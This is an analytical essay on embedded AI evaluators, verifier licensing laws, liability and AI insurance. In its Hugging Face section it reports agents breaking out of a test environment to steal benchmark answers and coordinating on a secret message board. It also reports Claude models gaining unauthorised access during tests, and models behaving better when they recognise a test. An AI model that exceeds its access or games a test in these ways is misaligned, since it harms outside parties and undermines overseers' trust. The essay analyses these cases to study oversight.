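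In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

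Gyges rejects the comparison with banks, because a bank cannot expel its supervisor but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff to check a company with thousands of employees, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Anthropic began to carry out its commitment on 15 October. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

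OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access". They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

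Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, since OpenAI grants access to what it decides each evaluation needs. The publication terms also leave OpenAI some control. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find the records. Apollo could not report the shutdown, but it could say that OpenAI declined to confirm some information and explain how that limits its conclusions.

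Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the commitments may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or money, or if developers give the findings little weight.

### Five conditions and a checklist

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter that more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) starts with independence. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest.

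The other four conditions concern the arrangement as a whole. Each developer should embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public. It should let them talk to its board and publish their evidence. Any redactions should be temporary and only protect things such as trade secrets, privacy and security. The developer should give evaluators the same access as its senior risk staff. It should also protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits, and their funding should continue after an unflattering report.

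The five conditions don't cover who pays when an evaluator misses a danger, and they don't require evaluators to carry insurance. The signatories mainly worried that developers might punish honest evaluators, a sensible worry when developers control access. But as a result, evaluators gain protection without taking on any duty to the people a missed danger might harm.

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR used for its pilot with the four developers. The evaluator records on a checklist whether it met each condition. The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts.

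In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticizes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of oil companies that had the same links to BP and Shell.

People involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1, so Bak-Coleman read it and wrote a second post about its gaps. One gap is that the checklist's employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses recently ended jobs and new job offers. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

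Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's shares. This might matter in Goodfire's case because Anthropic, if it still holds its stake, part-owns a company that is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman further objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that a developer can reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back.

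These are mostly gaps in the rules, not evidence that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR did tell its readers about them. An easy fix for the checklist would be to ask about the past few years and about pending offers, and donors could list their investments. The prospect of future access is much harder to deal with, because an evaluator knows, without any promise from the developer, that its next assessment depends on the company it is now assessing.

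Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that many donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, and replies that public trust depends on the structure, not on individual good faith. That seems right about trust, but the quality of the evaluations is a separate question. One could test it as the researchers in Gujarat did, by having someone else repeat part of the work.

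### A rating that METR could not guarantee

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 about its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, working only from the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new access terms. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

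Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. Some examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but left out of the public one led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

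This is useful advice, but it would make a very poor warranty. Suppose an evaluator had to pay for a $100 billion catastrophe whose risk it had rated low. If "low" means a chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $10 million. If it means 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $100 million. We can't tell from the October review which figure is right, and METR could not pay $100 billion in any case. The rating would also go out of date quickly, because it relies on the current model's limited capability and the next model may be more capable.

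Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science is too young for much "verifying" or "auditing" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A court would struggle to decide even whether an evaluator had been careless, because there is nothing like the building codes that French inspectors use.

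METR could still make a narrower promise, much like a French inspector's mission. For example, it could warrant that its staff had read the whole internal report, and it could afford to refund its costs or pay a modest penalty if they had not. Such a promise would have covered the false reports at the Harmon tower, but it would not compensate anyone for a danger that careful work missed.

In November METR published two more documents about Anthropic, this time with much greater access. They concern AI systems that speed up AI research, which could let capabilities grow faster than a developer can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

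Although METR had greater access, the public could read less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a fair reason, and METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most valuable.

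### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, a group of AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The public learned ten days later that the agents were responsible. According to the security company Snyk, OpenAI explained that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to see what the models could do. The models broke out of the closed test environment and into Hugging Face, looking for the benchmark's answers.

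Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

OpenAI had missed two defects. Its models were willing to attack another company to get a good score, and its test environment could not contain them. Outside testing had covered only part of this. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for its release, but such an evaluation focuses mainly on the model. It would not normally cover the developer's own test environments or a different, more capable model that the developer had not yet released.

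Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, arguing that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot judge from the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that public release is no longer "the important barrier for harm".

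The point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test at the end of development cannot prevent an accident during it. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion, because it intends to carry out the training-run assessments it recommends. It is less clear that an embedded evaluator would have prevented this attack. Someone would have had to check the test environment before the agents started work, and OpenAI's own staff, who had all the access they needed, did not find the weakness in time. But an evaluator would not have been rushing to get a benchmark result.

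After the damage was done, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises to understand what had happened, then published their own analysis. Their role was close to that of the NTSB after the Boston and Florida collapses, except that their access came from OpenAI's permission rather than legal authority.

Hugging Face was harmed first, since it had to deal with a serious intrusion before it knew who was behind it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has compensated it. No evaluator appears to have paid anything, which is reasonable if none had promised to check the test environment. The owner of the rotting wall could at least have paid for a better check, but Hugging Face could not have asked for one beforehand because it was outside any agreement between OpenAI and its evaluators.

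Evaluators can also cause accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The tests were misconfigured, so the models had internet access even though they had been told they were in a simulation. OpenAI has reported that two of its outside testers also had incidents, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

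In cases like these, the evaluator probably faces a greater liability risk than it does for missing a danger. A court can recognise that a tester was careless if it connected a model to the internet by mistake, and the owner of the affected system can show the damage. A negligence rule might therefore make evaluators run tests more carefully without making them look harder for hidden dangers.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Its first search, through about 141,000 records, had missed it. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR had not discovered anything at this point, but preparing for an outside check had led Anthropic to look again.

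### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

An evaluator's findings, like an agency manager's advice to an owner, are useful only if someone acts on them. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, attempts to measure this. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

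For 179 of these hazards, the risk was significant enough for the researchers to look for a specific response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. In 154 cases, or 86 percent, the researchers found no adequate response. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

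The 86 percent figure probably overstates how often developers do nothing, because it counts a company that quietly fixes a flaw as not having responded. Companies have reasons to keep fixes quiet, since a public fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Developers sometimes revise their work after outside criticism. For instance, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines they had discussed.

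Evaluators could measure how much developers fix in private by repeating each failed test on the company's next model and counting how many of the failures had gone. This would show whether the hazard was still there, but not whether the evaluation had caused the improvement, because the company might have found the flaw itself. French inspectors already do something similar when they list in their final report the unfavourable opinions that nobody acted on. The Belfer Center's researchers also recommend formal rules for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport.

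### An adviser whose client is the builder

In practice AI evaluators do resemble agency managers, since the client can ignore their advice and they lose little money when they are wrong.

Evaluators are in a weaker position in most other respects. They lack the agency manager's settled standard of care and compulsory insurance, and the company that hires them, or at least gives them access, is also the builder. This makes them more like the auditors in Gujarat before the reform. METR differs from those auditors because donors pay its costs, so a developer cannot cut off its funding, but a developer can still deny it access. Being able to report to the company's board, as the Forum recommends, would help a little, though the board is still part of the company.

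Embedding makes evaluators more like agency managers because they are present during the work. The adviser form requires the manager to keep someone on site, which gave the owner of the rotting wall its best argument, that the manager's representative could have seen the bad waterproofing while the wall was open. An evaluator who tests only a finished model can say that the fault was latent, but this would be much harder for a team that had spent four months watching the training run with access to the monitoring records.

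## Proposed and enacted laws for licensed AI verifiers

METR and Apollo work inside AI developers on terms that those developers agreed to. Some US legislators want to give outside evaluators an official status instead. Under their bills, a government would approve private bodies to certify or audit developers, and could withdraw its approval. The bills call these licensed verifiers "independent verification organisations".

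California enacted a law on licensed AI verifiers in September 2026. A Connecticut pilot is due to begin in October 2027, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire a verifier. In all three, the developer picks its own verifier. None requires the verifier to carry insurance, and only the federal bill addresses whether victims can sue the verifier.

### California drops the liability shield

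California's SB 813 originally offered developers who submitted to private certification a liability shield, a legal rule that protects a certified developer from some or all damages claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as civil immunity for harms caused by a certified AI model. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a weaker shield by May, a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with enough evidence.

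SB 813 passed without the shield, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. In July, the law professor Weil (2026) had written in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bill had failed. Under the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury, and the victim can argue that it was a poor one.

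Certification is voluntary. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for approving verifiers, including tests of their independence. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule would have made little difference in the case of the Florida footbridge, because Louis Berger's $61,000 fee might well have counted as a market rate, given that a rival had bid $63,000.

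The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. The law does not state what a verifier owes to someone harmed by a system it approved.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The software trade association BSA opposed them, partly because SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. That is a fair criticism of the text, though the agency still has time to set such qualifications.

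### Five verifiers in Connecticut

Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, on 27 May 2026, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) reports. A second act replaced its section on verifiers with a similar one, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The current version, section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers for a pilot that ends in March 2031.

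Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure that risk. Verifiers could therefore apply different standards, and a developer could choose the verifier whose standard suited it best.

A verified developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for a risk within the approved scope. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. The approved scope works much like a French inspector's mission, but it limits the developer's defence rather than the verifier's liability.

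The act requires verifiers to have policies on independence and conflicts of interest, but it does not specify who pays verifiers or whether a victim can sue them. The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the harm the verifier was checking for and the cause was a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That may be long enough to learn how many developers signed up, but it is probably too short to show whether verification prevents rare accidents.

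### The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of its backers, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and to add containment rules after the Hugging Face attack. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

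The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to retain a verifier if, over three years, the developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was doing enough about catastrophic risks, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer.

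The verifier would also have a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, a right METR lacks today. But it would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a kind of decision French building inspectors never have to make.

The word "retain" implies that the developer pays the verifier, but the bill sets no terms for the fee and leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It is stricter about a separate firm that would audit every year whether each large developer follows its own safety framework. That auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the findings. So Anthropic could not hire Goodfire for this audit if it still owned part of Goodfire, although OpenAI could.

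A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over losses that result when a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed becomes real. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove that misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require.

If a verifier knowingly files a false report and the AI system then destroys $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the equipment's owners could not sue the verifier. The bill forbids such a report, but its daily fines of up to $1 million apply to developers, so the verifier's main penalty under the bill would be losing its licence. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), does not mention this immunity.

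The case for giving verifiers some protection from liability is reasonable. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that backed SB 813, calls liability for an evaluated system that later causes harm "almost entirely unresolved" and warns that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. Few firms would take the job if one honest mistake could cost them billions, but addressing that concern does not require protecting verifiers that lie.

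### $500 million of damage to strangers

Suppose a certified AI agent, acting without human oversight, attacks the computer systems of several freight companies and destroys $500 million of equipment. Nobody is injured. The freight companies have no contract with the developer or the verifier, so they have to show that one of them was careless. The developer can pay whatever it owes, but the verifier has only $5 million in assets and insurance. If the verifier is open to ordinary negligence claims, the loss might fall like this:

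| Who was careless | Victims bear ($ million) | Developer pays ($ million) | Verifier pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Both, with 10 percent of the blame on the verifier | 0 to 45 | 450 to 495 | 5 |
| Verifier only | 495 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 500 | 0 | 0 |

When both the developer and the verifier are careless, the verifier's share is $50 million, but it can pay only $5 million. State law determines whether the developer pays the other $45 million or the victims bear that loss. None of the three texts changes that rule or makes the verifier more likely to be able to pay.

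The California law affects the result by letting the developer show the jury its audit. If the audit cut the chance of a verdict against the developer from 60 percent to 50, the developer's expected bill would fall from $300 million to $250 million. The victims would be $50 million worse off on average, even if the audit had missed the hazard. A friendly audit could therefore be worth far more to the developer than it cost. The text leaves open how much weight a jury should give the audit, and whether the victims can sue the verifier at all. (Under the immunity in the March 2025 version, as the Judiciary Committee described it, the victims would have borne the full $500 million.)

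In Connecticut the developer could use its verification in the same way if the approved scope included cyberattacks. If the attack had wiped data but left the equipment working, the parties might first have to argue over whether lost data is property damage, a term the act does not define. The act also leaves open how much weight the verification should carry and whether the verifier owes anything.

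The FRONTIER Act gives the developer no shield and does not specify how much weight a verifier's report carries in a victim's lawsuit. The size of the loss matters for the verifier. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A $500 million loss falls below both thresholds, so the freight companies could probably sue the verifier for negligence. The verifier might answer that the same weakness could have caused $2 billion of damage, so the loss did arise from a catastrophic risk. The bill does not settle that point. If the verifier lost the argument, it would be liable for a $500 million accident but immune for a $1.5 billion one.

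### Amodei's outline and the EU code

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation, includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside developers. A legal duty to accept testing would weaken the threat of lost access that evaluators now face. It would not by itself determine who pays the evaluator, or who compensates a victim when the evaluator misses a defect.

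The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary for developers. It calls for outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access and not to sue them for good-faith testing. Like the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, these terms mainly protect evaluators from developers. Whether a victim can sue an evaluator depends on national law.

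### The case for licensed verifiers

Weil traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets". Governments would license private regulators and hold them to public safety goals, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom turned that version into model legislation.

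Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. The French system shows that private firms can do compulsory safety checks under state approval, although its inspectors had decades of building codes to work from.

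Licensing might also help buyers. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI and would build accreditation before anything else, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Even a weak licence could keep out firms with no relevant expertise. Florida's Department of Transportation (FDOT) had a rule to keep such firms out of bridge review but did not check its own records.

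### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. An issuer that disliked one agency's likely grade could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Weil expects AI developers to look for lenient verifiers in the same way, so that competition rewards leniency instead of accuracy.

The usual defence of checkers paid by their clients is that a checker's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the research on this defence and lists the conditions under which it fails, including when one client provides a large part of the checker's income and when outsiders can't see the checker's mistakes. Both conditions seem likely to hold in frontier AI. Very few developers would reach the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, and a verifier with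 four equal clients would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left. A missed hazard might stay hidden for years or never cause an accident. None of the three texts stops a developer from changing verifiers after an unfavourable report.

The comparison with rating agencies is weaker for the FRONTIER Act than for a law with a liability shield. An issuer needed a good rating to sell its securities, but a developer under the federal bill would not need a pass before releasing a model. The verifier's criticisms would also reach the government before the developer could replace the verifier. The developer would still have a reason to prefer a lenient verifier, which would recommend fewer expensive changes.

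Supporters of licensing answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient with its clients. The FRONTIER Act would require revocation if models a verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer had not carried out. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing, as French inspectors do.

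Weil replies that the government would need technical expertise to police verifiers, and that its lack of this expertise was the reason for using them. He would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers have money at stake in the assessment.

Evidence from Gujarat supports at least part of his objection, because the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest there. None of the three AI texts includes the Gujarat reform's assigned auditors or common payment pool.

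But officials could catch some bad work without matching a verifier's expertise, for instance by inspecting its test records. The FRONTIER Act would also let them order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If they used this power often and at random, with a different verifier each time, it would come close to the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require any of this. Revoking a verifier's license may also be hard when there are only a few verifiers, because its clients would have to find another at short notice.

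### A certifier and its breast implants

The French company PIP sold breast implants under EU rules that required an approved private body to certify its quality system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to do this. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone in its implants. PIP then went bankrupt, which made the certifier an obvious target for patients seeking compensation.

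One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. The firm had made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but had never looked at its business records or tested the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a certifier had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a product might break the rules, but had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. The court left the rules on when a certifier must compensate patients to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland that June. In 2020 the same court accepted, in a health insurer's lawsuit, that a certifier could in principle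 owe damages, and sent that case back to a lower court.

French courts were harder on TÜV Rheinland. In January 2017 a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay some 20,000 women €3,000 each, about €60 million in total, as an advance on damages that courts would set later. In a separate case in 2021, a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent.

Schmitt lost mainly because the certifier's duties were narrow. Agency managers can use the same defence, and so could an AI verifier whose licence required it to read the developer's safety documents but not to test the model. The FRONTIER Act requires much more of verifiers, so they would find it harder to excuse missed hazards, but its immunity provision would still block the largest claims.

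Langenbucher argues against applying financial-market proposals for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to AI checkers. She prefers accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's approved certifiers, along with public disclosure of testing methods. TÜV Rheinland was one of those certifiers, so accreditation would probably also need some surprise checks, which the EU now requires for makers of medical devices.

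## Insurers and warranty providers as AI evaluators

The licensed verifiers in the California, Connecticut and federal texts would earn the same fee whether or not their findings were right. A few companies already sell something closer to the warranty that a manager at risk gives. They test an AI system and promise compensation if it later fails in a specified way. So far they mostly cover ordinary business products, such as loan models and customer service agents.

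### Testing and insuring the same system

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, under the name aiSure. In one version, a company that sells an AI tool guarantees its accuracy to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Munich Re's 2024 white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a vendor promising that its model will catch at least 99 percent of fraudulent transactions. If the model catches fewer, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody has to be legally liable for the insurer to pay.

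Munich Re's own specialists examine the model, its data and its past performance, and their findings determine the premium. For generative AI, they want to evaluate the model on one specified task and agree beforehand on what counts as an error. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes a version of this insurance, sold through another insurer, Mosaic, that covers up to 15 million euros or dollars.

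Armilla sells a similar performance warranty and a liability policy, which pays when outsiders claim compensation for an AI system's mistakes. The liability coverage includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), leaks of private data and damage to property. Armilla reviews each system itself but writes the insurance on behalf of larger insurers, who bear the losses. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists limits of $25 million per customer and $5 million per model.

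The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests AI agents against a standard it wrote, AIUC-1, certifies them and sells insurance on them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the audit results affect the price of cover and whether AIUC offers it. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a voice AI company's policy, which covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AIUC's limit as $50 million.

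| | Munich Re's aiSure | Armilla's warranty | Armilla's liability policy | AIUC's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Model misses an agreed target | Model misses the target Armilla verified | An outsider claims for an AI mistake | An AI agent fails |
| Limit | 15 million through Mosaic | One year's cost of the model (2024 sample terms) | $5 million per model, $25 million per customer | $50 million |
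| Who tests | Munich Re | Armilla | Armilla | AIUC, while an outside auditor collects evidence |
| Who carries the loss | Munich Re and partners | Chaucer, Greenlight Re, Swiss Re | Chaucer, AXIS, Convex | Traditional insurers |

Only Munich Re clearly both does the testing and carries much of the loss. Armilla and AIUC look more like evaluators working for an insurer. A bad assessment might cost them commission, and their backers might withdraw, but another company pays most or all of the claim.

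Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* discusses the criticism that AIUC has a reason to pass agents because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, which is a fair answer to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself. Zeltser also points out that the vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent to certify, and that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

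Munich Re and Armilla have both advertised cover for the model that the lending company MKIII uses to predict whether borrowers will default. Munich Re's *Case Study* mentions training on more than 5 million loan records. Armilla (2025) announced its own warranty three months later, after testing the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness. It is unclear whether both are in force at the same time. A model like this suits insurance because borrowers repay or default within a few years, so an insurer can compare the predictions with what happened. An evaluator looking for signs of scheming has no comparable set of records.

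### A warranty on a $400,000 loan model

The *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), from the broker One80 Intermediaries, gives enough of Armilla's terms to work through an example, though the terms may have changed since.

Suppose a lender pays $400,000 a year for a model that predicts defaults. Armilla assesses the model for a fee of $10,000 to $20,000 and verifies that it classifies 95 percent of applicants correctly. A one-year warranty costs another 3 to 5 percent of the subscription, or $12,000 to $20,000. Six months later, accuracy has dropped to 88 percent, and the lender has lost $1.5 million on bad loans.

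The lender must first notify the vendor and give it time to fix the model. The lender can then claim from Armilla with no deductible, up to the model's annual cost. It therefore collects at most $400,000 and bears the other $1.1 million, unless it can recover more from the vendor.

The lender may collect nothing if the vendor changed the model after the assessment in a way that affected its performance, or if the lender's data were much worse than the data Armilla tested. The warranty also excludes cyberattacks, terrorism, any activity involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs to make the model fail.

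These exclusions are sensible for a loan model, but they would exclude from coverage most of what frontier evaluators test for. If someone tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, at least two of the exclusions would probably apply. The warranty also pays only the model's buyer, and the victims would be third parties. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI was testing its own models and there was no buyer.

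### Paying below a ceiling instead of above it

Under a guaranteed maximum price, the manager at risk pays all costs above the ceiling, whereas an insurer pays only up to its policy limit, however large the loss, and someone else bears the rest. In the earlier example of $500 million in damage to freight companies, Armilla's liability policy would pay at most $5 million for the one model involved, or 1 percent of the damage. AIUC's $50 million in coverage would pay for 10 percent.

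The manager at risk also runs the job. It hires the subcontractors and can tell one of them to redo a wall. An insurer can't direct a developer's engineers, and can only set conditions, charge more or refuse cover.

Munich Re has an unusually strong version of these powers for products built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company maintains. If the foundation model gets worse, Munich Re may pause the cover, change the performance threshold or adjust the price. This protects Munich Re, but the customer can lose its cover just when it needs it most. The power to pause cover would do more for safety if the customer could not legally operate without insurance.

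### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Businesses may already have some cover for AI losses under general policies that never mention AI. Some insurers are now removing that cover. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available to US insurers in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader one. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a press report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

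An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have no current plans to use theirs, though they could do so at a later renewal with little warning. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers* also says most of the exclusions are not yet in force. Armilla would benefit if customers thought they were, so this statement is fairly good evidence.

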